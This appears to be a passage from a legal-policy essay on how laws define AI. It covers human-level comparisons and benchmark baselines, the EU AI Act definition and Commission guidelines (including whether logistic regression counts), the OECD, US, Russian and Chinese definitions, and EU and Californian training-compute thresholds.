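The law's purpose should guide the choice of which human to compare a system with. It makes sense to use a competent practitioner with the usual tools if legislators worry about machines replacing professionals, or an amateur if they worry about what amateurs could do with a model's help. The Russian text refers only to human intellectual activity, so it allows either comparison.

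### Which tasks

How a system compares with a human can differ between tasks in the same profession. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study in which language models were accurate at making the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the possible diagnoses beforehand, both of which are part of a doctor's work.

The people who build a test also bias it, often for good reasons. The journal cases in the Microsoft study are hard and instructive, and none of the patients is healthy. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms, so a system that found a rare disease in everyone it examined would not be penalized for them.

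*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by Google researchers, instead uses questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five AI models got it wrong in four tries. A company that wanted to prove its model falls short of people would choose this exam, even if an agency had used the medical cases to argue the opposite.

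It would be fairer to sample from the work that the developer advertises or that customers give the model. This method would suit the Russian definition of a large foundation model, which depends on what the program is intended to do and on its use for many different tasks.

### Which measure

Kelly and colleagues designed their exam to measure consistency. It has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. The weakest of the 18 passed 18.6% of families. When one success per family was enough, the top five all scored 100%.

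Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that consistency matters most when a model works unsupervised through many steps. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete fewer than half of its 25-step tasks without an error.

But a court would need the same measure for people. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The comparable figure for the best model is its single-attempt score of 97.8%, not the models' 85.8%. The best model therefore scored above the raters, even though the researchers had selected questions that were easy for people and hard for machines.

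Someone with a 90.8% chance on each question, independent of the others, would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time. The true figure for people is probably higher, since their mistakes tend to fall on the same questions, but the reported human score covers only single attempts. Some evidence suggests that human error is partly random too. In a test described in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people answered questions they had previously got wrong, and their second answers were only moderately consistent with their first.

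Cost can also reverse a ranking. The doctors in the study by Nori and colleagues ordered tests and visits costing $2,963 per case on average. OpenAI's o3 model, used on its own, was right far more often, at 78.6%, but its tests and visits cost $7,850 per case. One version of MAI-DxO was more accurate than the doctors and cheaper, at 79.9% and about $2,400. In a legal text, "results" more naturally means the quality of the output than its price or speed, and a test based on speed alone would cover pocket calculators.

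### How close, and at what date

SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, illustrates both problems. Its makers once said that its human baseline of 83.7% was higher than the score of any model they had tested, the best of which scored 81.9%. They have since struck out the claim. The baseline came from nine people. If one of them had scored 20 points lower, the human average would have fallen by 2.2 points, putting it below the best model's score.

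Other human baselines are weaker still. The early human evidence for the hidden tasks of the first ARC-AGI benchmark, a set of abstract puzzles, came from two people, who scored 97% and 98%. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced the successor, warns that results vary with the participants, their motivation, the time allowed and the interface. Romero and colleagues report that a 2025 review by Kevin Wei and co-authors found pervasive faults in human baselines, including small convenience samples, different tests for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty.

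Deciding whether results are "comparable" therefore requires two allowances, one for chance and one for a legal tolerance, meaning how much worse than a person a system may be and still count. If the accountants in the example typically differ from their average by 10 points, that average can be estimated from a sample of 20 only to within about five points either way. Medical regulators face a question similar to the legal tolerance when a company claims that a new drug is no worse than an old one, and they expect the company to set the margin before the trial. With a tolerance of 15 points, the accounts program would be comparable or better in every row of the table, so a regulator who sets the tolerance after seeing the scores is in effect choosing the outcome.

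The date of the comparison matters because a developer can improve a system without retraining the model. Nori and colleagues found that their panel of simulated doctors raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points. A model might fall short of human level at release and reach it a month later inside someone else's product. For an alleged breach, the regulator should test the version in service at the time of the conduct in question. A developer deciding whether to comply has to estimate in advance whether the system's results will be comparable to a human's.

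### Who has to prove it

Legal systems generally require an authority seeking a penalty to prove its case, and a company seeking a benefit to show that it qualifies. The burden of proving that a model meets the Russian definition could therefore fall on different parties. An agency that accused a foreign company of ignoring its duties would have to show that the company's model is a large foundation model, while a Russian developer applying for sovereign or national status would have to show the same about its own. The first situation is hypothetical until Russia sets specific penalties.

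The burden of proof matters more than usual here because human data are scarce and expensive. The 21 doctors spent about 150 hours producing 764 diagnoses, an average of 11.8 minutes each, for 56 cases in one field. A law on "intellectual tasks" could require such data for translation, programming, accounting and many other tasks, and the party with the burden loses wherever nobody has collected them.

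A legislature can use a presumption to shift the burden of proof to the developer. The EU, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise. A similar rule could presume that systems above a given size produce human-level results. This seems fairer than leaving the whole burden on the agency, since the developer has the model and the internal test results.

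Companies also publish evidence that can be used against them. Microsoft's researchers wrote in 2025 that their system was four times as accurate as experienced physicians, and an agency could quote that sentence. The company could respond by citing the paper's limitations, including that the physicians were not allowed to use search engines and that none were specialists.

To judge such evidence, a regulator could borrow from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models in chemistry and biology. It requires reports to give the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer with no human baseline must explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible and offer another point of reference.

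The regulator should also keep its questions secret. Otherwise, a company seeking state support could train its model on them, and one hoping to escape the law could train its model to fail. Google keeps 432 of the exam's 544 questions private, partly to stop developers from training their models on them.

### A human standard that moves

The human standard changes as people increasingly work with AI. Nori and colleagues barred their human participants from using search engines, partly because some now show AI-written summaries, which would have mixed the machine's ability into the human score. If a law compares the best available model with a professional who uses it, the model's own ability becomes part of the human standard. A translation tool that matched translators when a law took effect could later do worse than translators who revise its output, and the law would then no longer cover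 it, even though neither the tool nor the law's wording had changed.

A drafter can prevent this by specifying that the comparison is with people who work without generative AI. A court could reach the same result by reading "human intellectual activity" to exclude the machine's share of the work. In either case, it would still be difficult to find skilled people who work unaided. If their skills decline from lack of practice, the standard falls and the law gradually covers weaker systems.

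None of this helps the owner of a frontier system much. The Russian text requires only comparable results, and a modest rise in the human standard would not close the gap between 83% and 36%. The objection is strong for narrow tools that perform close to the human level, where a few points decide whether the results are comparable.

### Strong at one task, weak at another

Kaggle, the Google platform that hosts *Humanity's First Exam*, uses the term "jagged intelligence" for models that outdo people in one field and fail at something a child could do. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is "at human level", because its level varies from task to task. In the exam, errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. Rojas reports that the largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths, at 31%, and miscounted objects, at 23%.

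*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. It gives each model a capability value and each benchmark a difficulty value. The predicted score depends on the difference between the two, and is 50% when they are equal. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for about 81% of the variation on average. But Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, and Ho and colleagues accept that capability is not really a single number. The scale is useful for ranking models against each other, but it provides little direct evidence of whether any of them matches a person.

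The comparison also depends on how scores are combined. The study that HealthDay describes plots scores in five domains of clinical reasoning as a polygon and uses its area as the overall score. If the five axes are evenly spaced, a model with perfect scores in four domains and zero in the fifth averages 80% but fills only 60% of the maximum area. A legislator who requires a single overall level would have to choose between an average, which lets strengths offset weaknesses, and a measure that gives uneven performance a lower score.

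The general Russian definition of AI avoids the choice by treating each task separately. The definition of a large foundation model is less clear on this point. If a court read it to require human-level results in every intellectual task, a frontier model could fall outside the law because it counts mugs poorly, and the category could end up almost empty. Legislators are unlikely to have wanted that.

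Uneven ability is therefore a poor defence for frontier systems, which reach professional level in enough kinds of work to meet any reasonable threshold. It is a better defence for a mid-sized model that summarises documents well but does little else at a human standard. Conversely, an agency could bring almost any program under the definition by choosing the task that the program does best, so the tasks need to be fixed before testing starts.

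### Better than people, but unlike them

Some systems do things unlike anything a human faculty does. A program that forecasts the weather for the whole planet does not imitate a human forecaster, and no person could do its calculations in time to be useful. The general Russian and Kazakh definitions also require a system to imitate human cognitive functions, so the words "or exceeding" are not enough to cover such a program.

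"Designed to" wording is a partial answer, because it directs a court to the developer's purpose. Section 238(g) in the United States and the Russian category of large foundation models both use it, and neither requires a system to resemble people. The weakness of such wording is that developers write the documents that record their intentions.

The objection has almost no force for frontier language models, because people also write, translate, program and diagnose, so the models' results can be compared with theirs. If such a model solves a problem that everyone had failed to solve, it has exceeded the human result. The objection still applies to specialised scientific models, which are more naturally compared with an older computer method. A law meant to cover those models would do better to name that method as the standard or drop the comparison with people.

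## Applying a definition based on technique, inference or output

Legislators can define AI by how developers built a system, how it arrives at its outputs, or what kind of output it produces, rather than by comparing it with people. The EU began with a definition based on technique and moved to one based on inference. China's national measures use technique and output.

### The EU's list of techniques

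The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021. It defined an AI system as software that met two conditions. The developer had to have used at least one technique from a list in Annex I, and the software had to be able to generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The annex had three entries:

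1. Machine learning, including deep learning.
2. Logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems.
3. Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (a way of revising estimates as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods.

A company could have checked the first condition by asking its engineers which methods they had used. But the third entry included statistical approaches and search methods, so a program that fits a straight line through last year's sales to forecast next year's could have counted as an AI system, as could one that looks for the shortest delivery route. In member states' comments compiled as *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), Ireland objected that the definition could capture ordinary automated processes. According to another comment, in the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles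 1-29, Annexes I-IV)*, the word "software" could exclude AI that exists purely in hardware.

A fixed list also goes out of date, because a developer using a new technique stays outside the law until someone adds the technique to the list. The Commission planned to update the annex through delegated acts, which let it amend parts of a law without a new legislative procedure. The draft recital, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, gave market and technological developments as the reason for updates.

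The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, narrowed the definition in two steps. Its November 2021 compromise, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), required a system to work out how to achieve its objectives by "learning, reasoning or modelling", partly to exclude traditional software that people do not normally consider AI. A year later, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) limited the definition to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and deleted both the annex and the Commission's power to amend it. The stated aim was again to distinguish AI more clearly from "more classical software systems".

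The 2022 text still mentioned statistical methods after the annex was removed. A recital (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble) described machine learning as including logistic regression, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation, which moved most of the annex's third entry into its first. The adopted Act has no list of techniques in its definition, but its recital 12, which guides interpretation but is not binding, still names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as the techniques that enable a system to infer.

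### The seven elements of Article 3(1)

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), document C(2025) 5053, divide the adopted definition into seven elements. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The table follows the Commission's reading.

| Element | Required? | Effect |
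|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Yes | Covers hardware and software, including quantum and biological computers |
| Designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy | Yes, but some independence is enough | Excludes tools that a person controls by hand throughout |
| May exhibit adaptiveness after deployment | No | Excludes nothing; a system that stops learning before release still counts |
| Has explicit or implicit objectives | Yes, of either kind | Excludes almost nothing |
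| Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Yes | Separates AI from other software |
| Outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Yes, but the list is open | Excludes very little |
| Outputs can influence physical or virtual environments | Yes, but the ability is enough | Excludes very little |

Only the word "infers" can exclude a payroll program whose rules an accountant wrote by hand, because the program meets the definition's other requirements. It runs on a machine. It calculates wages without anyone controlling each figure, which the Commission accepts as autonomy even if a clerk has to type in the hours. Its objective is correct pay, and its outputs change employees' bank balances. It does not adapt, but the definition does not require it to.

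Article 3(1) requires a system to infer *how* to generate outputs. The Commission takes this to refer to the building phase, when a system derives a model or algorithm from data or from encoded knowledge. Engineers usually say that a model performs inference when it turns an input into an output, but that meaning alone would exclude little, because every program turns inputs into outputs. A spam filter qualifies under Article 3(1) because it learned to recognise spam from thousands of labelled emails. The payroll program does not, because people wrote its rules, and recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons".

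This distinction works well for machine learning but poorly for expert systems, whose rules also come from people. The Commission nevertheless counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, because they draw conclusions about new patients from specialists' encoded knowledge. Data Protection Report, a legal blog, traces the contradiction to recital 12 and concludes that the guidelines made it worse.

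The two can be reconciled, because a programmer decided every step of the payroll program, whereas the developer of an expert system supplies facts and rules and leaves a separate program, the inference engine, to combine them. The Council's 2022 recitals described logic-based systems in these terms. Coverage then depends on how programmers arrange the code. A tax office that put its rules into an inference engine would have an AI system, but one that wrote the same rules as a fixed sequence of steps would not, even if both programs gave every taxpayer the same answer.

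### The systems that the Commission leaves out

Paragraphs 40 to 51 of the guidelines describe four groups of systems outside the definition. The European Commission's general reason, in paragraph 41, is that some systems infer only narrowly and have a limited capacity to "analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output". The reference to adjusting output is odd, since a system does not need to adapt after deployment to count as AI.

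The first group, in paragraphs 42 to 45, consists of systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up established methods. Some use machine learning, such as a physics-based weather simulation in which a learned model approximates the behaviour of clouds, or a satellite network that predicts traffic to allocate bandwidth. The Commission excludes them on the ground that the learned part improves computational performance and does not adjust a decision-making model "in an intelligent way". A neural network that produced the whole weather forecast would be harder to exclude on this ground, because it would have no physics model to speed up.

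The least controversial group is basic data processing (paragraphs 46 and 47), which includes databases that filter customers by purchase, ordinary spreadsheets, and dashboards that display sales without recommending how to increase them. These programs follow fixed instructions and do not learn, reason or model at any stage. The boundary is still not entirely clear, because databases sort records and the Commission also lists sorting among the operations by which expert systems reason.

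Paragraph 48 excludes classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb that programmers supply where an exact solution would take too long. The Commission's example is a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions without having learned from data. The OECD, by contrast, describes IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which also relied on search, as an AI system with a "prodigious ability to reason".

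The last group, in paragraphs 49 to 51, is simple prediction. It includes programs that use last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast, or that tell customers the average time a complaint takes.

### How a technique can become too old to be AI

For the first group, the Commission suggests treating a system's use "in consolidated manner for many years" as an indicator that it does not go beyond basic data processing. The guidelines do not specify how many years or define "consolidated", which presumably means well established.

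Suppose a lender adopts a new kind of statistical model in 2026. Because the model is new, its age gives no reason to exclude it. By 2046 every lender uses it, and the indicator now favours exclusion, even though the mathematics is the same, the Act may be the same, and a rejected applicant is no better off. The guidance therefore builds in definitional drift. McCarthy complained that people stop calling a thing AI once it works, and the guidance would make that habit a rule of interpretation.

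The indicator could in principle apply to frontier systems too, because most current chatbots use the transformer, a neural network design that dates from 2017 and is already in use almost everywhere. But age is only evidence of whether a system goes beyond basic data processing, and no court is likely to find that a frontier model does only basic data processing. The indicator is more likely to exclude simpler methods, which may not go beyond basic processing anyway.

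The Commission's approach has some merit. Data Protection Report suggests that the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks people do not yet fully understand. Long use can reveal those risks. The EU's law on genetically modified organisms also exempts some long-used techniques, but on the basis of a safety record as well as age. Age alone is weak evidence of safety. A method for ranking benefit claimants, for example, may last for decades because it is cheap and few claimants can find out how it works.

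A footnote to the same sentence mentions a transitional clause, Article 111(2), for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026. As Data Protection Report explains, the high-risk duties apply to such a system only if someone substantially modifies it or a public authority uses it. The clause protects existing products, whereas the age indicator could exclude a new product that uses an old method. The 2026 amendment, available in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, postponed the high-risk duties after the Commission wrote its footnote, so the current dates are in the amended Act.

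### When an average would do as well

The other unusual test, in paragraph 49, excludes every system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if the system technically uses machine learning. As worded, this applies to any system that performs no better than a trivial program, though the Commission evidently had the trivial programs themselves in mind.

Read literally, the definition excludes some systems because they perform badly. A company might train a neural network to rank job applicants and find that it predicts their later performance no better than assuming that everyone will be average. The network would fall outside the definition until the company improved it, even though applicants have more reason to fear it before the improvement than after.

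The result also depends on how performance is measured. Suppose a tax office checks 10,000 returns, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its program flags 160 of the fraudulent returns and 300 honest ones, so it makes 340 mistakes and is 96.6% accurate. A rule that treats every return as honest makes only 200 mistakes and is 98% accurate, but it catches no fraud. The program is therefore excluded from the definition of AI if the measure is accuracy, but not if it is the number of frauds found. A regulator would have to choose the measure, the data and the basic rule to compare against, much as it must choose which humans to test under the Russian definition.

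A sensible court would probably apply the paragraph only to its examples, all of which predict averages or something close to them. It could then ask whether the system uses a basic rule, which its documentation should show, and ignore how well a different rule might have performed.

### Is logistic regression AI?

The most consequential dispute over the guidelines concerns logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Its formula is:

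p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Here p is the probability, each x is a fact about the case, and each b is a weight. The developer gives the computer past cases with known outcomes, and the computer finds the weights that make those outcomes most probable. Suppose a benefits office uses only the number of late documents to predict which claims contain errors. If the computer finds b₀ = −3 and b₁ = 0.8, a claim with two late documents has an estimated error probability of about 20%, and one with five has about 73%.

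Paragraph 42 appears to place linear and logistic regression outside the Act. It excludes systems that improve optimisation or that speed up and approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods", and it gives both types of regression as examples of those methods. Data Protection Report considered this potentially very important for banks and insurers, which often use regression for credit scoring and underwriting. If authorities accepted the exclusion, the high-risk duties would not apply to many systems.

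The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) disagreed the day after the draft guidelines came out. Its statement, *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), argues that paragraph 42 mentions regression only in the context of improving optimisation. Paragraph 45 contrasts changes that make a system run better with adjustments to its decision-making model. A regression that helps decide who gets public assistance belongs in the second category, so it stays in scope. ICCL also argues that the guidelines conflict with recital 12, under which inference goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". Any one of the three should be enough, yet the Commission concedes that the excluded models can infer and still treats them as basic data processing. ICCL calls the age indicator "bizarre" and regards performance as another excuse. The Commission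 kept all these passages when it formally adopted the guidelines in July.

The Act gives the Commission's position some support. Recital 12 requires a distinction between AI and "simpler traditional software systems or programming approaches", and that distinction would mean little if every fitted curve were AI. Logistic regression is old and well understood, and an official can read each of its weights, which is impossible in practice with a large neural network. Paragraph 42 also names the method, which suggests that the Commission meant to exclude ordinary regression.

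ICCL still has the better argument where regression is used to help make decisions about people. The benefits office's computer derived its weights from data, which is how recital 12 describes inference, and no official wrote the figure 0.8. A recital in the Council's 2022 text expressly called logistic regression machine learning, but the adopted Act omits it, so it is only evidence of what the negotiators understood. The Commission's position also has a technical difficulty, because a neural network with a single output and no intermediate layers can be exactly the same formula as a logistic regression. If only one of them counts as AI, the classification depends on the label the developer chose.

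Even if ICCL is right about regression, developers could try to avoid the Act by changing the form of a program. The benefits office could run the regression once, turn the weights into a points table, and have a programmer write "add eight points for each late document" into ordinary software. The finished program would follow fixed rules, but it is doubtful that natural persons "solely" defined them, since the eight came from the data. *What are AI systems?* (Meinel, Baum and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as an opening for regulatory arbitrage, in which a company picks a technical form to escape a rule. The paper uses one borderline case, COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, to show that technically simple software can produce high-risk outcomes. It proposes replacing technical complexity with "limited controllability" as the sign of an AI system. This fits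 the Act's purpose better, but regulators would need a way to measure control, and a simple points table might be quite controllable and still unfair.

### The OECD definitions and "human-defined objectives"

Meinel and colleagues attribute the EU's move away from defining AI by technique partly to the OECD. The OECD's 2019 definition covered a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. It did not refer to any technique or require inference, so the payroll program would arguably have met it.

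Under the OECD's current definition, adopted on 8 November 2023, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs, its objectives may be "explicit or implicit", and its outputs may include content. According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the revision was partly meant to clarify the objectives and underscore the role of input. Adding "content" made clear that text and image generators count. Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and Sanchez argue that a definition with this word already captures generative AI, so a legislature does not need a separate scope definition for it.

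The OECD's March 2024 explanatory memorandum on its definition extends "infer how to generate outputs" to the building phase, a reading that the Commission later adopted for the EU. It also acknowledges that the definition covers systems from simple to complex, and that legislators may need further criteria to narrow it for a particular purpose. This breadth is workable for the OECD because its principles impose no fines. The EU used nearly the same words in a law that does impose fines, and the Commission later tried to narrow the definition through the four exclusions.

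The revision also removed the words "human-defined". Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* explains this as recognition that AI systems can learn new objectives. Another reason is that a developer may train a model on millions of conversations without ever writing down the goals that its behaviour comes to reflect. Under the old wording, the developer could have argued that no human had defined those goals, an argument that the phrase "implicit objectives" now rules out.

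The older phrase remains in force elsewhere, as the table shows.

| Text | Objectives | Outputs | Learning or inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Human-defined | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Not required |
| EU proposal, 2021 | Human-defined | Also content | A technique from Annex I |
| US: 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | Human-defined | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Builds models by automated analysis and uses "model inference" |
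| OECD, 2023 | Explicit or implicit | Also content | Infers how to generate outputs |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | Explicit or implicit | Also content | Infers how to generate outputs |
| Russia: large foundation model | "Defined by a person" | Information, decisions, predictions | Trained on datasets |

The American text comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and is in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 reused it nine days before the OECD dropped the phrase. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the statute remains.

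### Agents that set their own sub-goals

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps and chooses the steps itself. Suppose a retailer tells an agent to cut delivery costs by 10%. The agent decides to compare carriers, writes a program to test routes and instructs a second agent to negotiate prices. No person defined these intermediate goals, so a lawyer might argue that the agent falls outside the American and Russian definitions.

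The argument is weak under the American statute, which covers a system that "can" make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. The retailer defined the objective of saving 10%, and the statute does not require a person to have chosen every intermediate goal. The second agent took its instructions from a program, but it could also have taken them from a person, and the statute requires only that ability. The OECD reaches a similar result by holding that one can always trace a system's objectives back to the human who began its development, even though some systems develop sub-objectives or set objectives for other systems.

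A system that acquires an unintended goal in training is a harder case, but it would still be covered as long as it could also do what people ask. Only a system that could not pursue any human objective would clearly fall outside the definition, and such a system would probably have few buyers. A developer using this defence in court would also have to argue that its product pursues goals no person gave it, which is likely to alarm a regulator more than an ordinary breach of the rules would.

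The Russian category leaves slightly more room for argument. In Pepeliaev Group's translation, the program makes decisions or predicts outcomes "based on objectives defined by a person", while Interfax's version has "targets set by a human operator". A developer who sets an objective in advance and then lets the program run alone is a person but may not be an operator. Pepeliaev Group's broader wording makes more sense in a definition that covers models at every stage from development to use. Like the human comparison, this phrase can only exclude models from the law, and it should rarely exclude today's frontier models, since their users keep giving them tasks.

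### China's definitions by technique and by output

China's Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services took effect on 10 January 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They define deep synthesis as technology that uses deep learning, virtual reality or other generative and synthetic algorithms to produce text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes and other online information. The examples include answering questions, replacing faces and imitating voices.

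The definition lists techniques, but the words "or other" leave the list open. An alternative to deep learning would therefore still be covered if it generates or synthesises something. The mention of virtual reality makes the definition over-inclusive if the aim is to regulate AI, since it could cover a virtual museum in which artists drew every object by hand. This breadth may be appropriate for a rule against deceptive media, because a convincing fake can mislead viewers however it was made.

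The Interim Measures of 2023 define generative AI technology without reference to techniques, as models and related technologies that can generate content such as text, images, audio and video. This wording will probably stay current longer, because it would cover a successor to the transformer without amendment. A chatbot open to the public in mainland China meets both this definition and the earlier one, so its provider has to follow both sets of rules.

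Neither definition covers AI that assesses or identifies people without generating content, such as a model that scores benefit claims or recognises faces in a crowd. Such a model may do more harm than a program that writes poems. Separate Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover some of this AI in online services.

Agents are a less obvious problem for the output test. A travel-booking agent built on a language model may book a flight and show the user only a confirmation. The model generates text while it works, so the technology is generative AI. But the Interim Measures apply to services that provide generated content to the public, and the provider could argue that it sells bookings rather than content. This argument would be easier to make for a service that only operates other software than for most current agents, which also write messages or reports.

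### Frontier models and the systems in dispute

A frontier language model meets all these definitions with little dispute. Its developer trains it to predict the next piece of text in its training data, which the Commission lists as a form of machine learning. It generates content, and people give it objectives. The American statute does not mention "content", but this hardly helps a developer avoid the definition, since a language model also makes recommendations, and the Commission notes that generated text can be understood technically as a sequence of predictions. In the EU, the more important question for a frontier developer is whether its model is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, which depends partly on training compute. The guidelines on Article 3(1) do not address that question.

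Disputes are mainly over simple software with serious consequences, such as regressions, points tables and expert systems that help decide about benefits, insurance or bail. Linklaters' *EU – Guidance on “AI systems”* calls the definition opaque and the guidelines even less clear, but concludes that whether software meets the definition has little practical importance outside regulated uses. The Commission likewise expects the Act to impose no duties for the vast majority of AI systems.

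Data Protection Report points out that arguing that a tool is not AI is a poor defence for a prohibited practice, because fines reach 7% of worldwide annual turnover and the practice probably breaks other laws too. The definition is worth examining closely for high-risk uses, where fines reach 3%. Neither the authorities nor the courts have to follow the guidance in paragraph 42, so an insurer takes a risk if it relies on that paragraph to keep its regression model outside the Act.

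## Counting training compute and parameters against a legal threshold

Legislators who want to regulate only the most capable models can set a threshold for training compute, which is easier to establish than capability. Capability tests require a finished model, and developers can dispute the choice of tests. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts because they have to reserve chips in advance, and a regulator can check the figure against their records. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable, though the two are only loosely related. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an "imperfect proxy", but the Commission uses it because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily.

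### The formula

The usual estimate of training compute is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (those used to process each piece of data), and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) processed in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. If a developer trains on the same data several times, D includes every repetition.

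A dense model uses every parameter for every token, so N is the total number of parameters. A sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, sends each token to a few of its many groups of parameters and leaves the rest idle. The Commission writes the formula with the total number of parameters, but offers it only for some dense models. Its general method multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass, which for a sparse model implies counting only the active parameters.

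The formula leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text, and any compute the developer uses to produce training data. A developer can instead estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours, the Commission assumes a peak of 300 trillion operations a second per chip and 50% utilisation, and gets about 10^23 FLOP.

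Under the guidelines, an estimate should be accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith for a model that actually used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU's upper threshold. But it would have to keep monitoring its compute and notify the Commission if better records showed that the model had exceeded the threshold.

### The EU's two lines

The EU AI Act sets no compute threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose. The Commission's non-binding guidelines supply an "indicative criterion", which a model meets if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. Recital 98 of the Act treats such models as general.

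The criterion has exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is outside the category even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still qualifies if, exceptionally, it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore to carry systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run, so a notification can be due before the model exists.

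A provider can argue against the presumption in its notification, but evidence such as benchmark results must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will not accept safety measures as a reason, because it considers that the risk remains and needs continuous management. The stricter duties apply while the Commission decides. A provider's best argument may be that its competitors have moved ahead, because the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification rather than with a fixed level of ability.

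A model below 10^25 can still meet the Act's test directly if it matches the most advanced models, although for now only compute thresholds trigger the duty to notify. The Commission can also designate a model under Annex XIII, whose criteria include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the model's reach. The annex presumes that reach is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons.

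Under another indicative criterion in the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. For a model without systemic risk, the new provider's documentation need only cover the modification. For one with systemic risk, the modified model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission.

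The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The 10^26 line in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 counts both integer and floating-point operations towards its threshold of 10^26. The law covers only foundation models, meaning models trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Fine-tuning is further training for a particular purpose. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and learns from how its attempts are scored.

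The state definition is a fixed cut-off, so a model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model and one trained with 9.9 × 10^25 is not, regardless of how well either performs. The definition creates no presumption for a developer to rebut and gives officials no way to add a smaller model. Legislators knew that it left out models that might matter. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the exclusion of models below the compute line among several changes made to meet opponents' concerns. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature accepts that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

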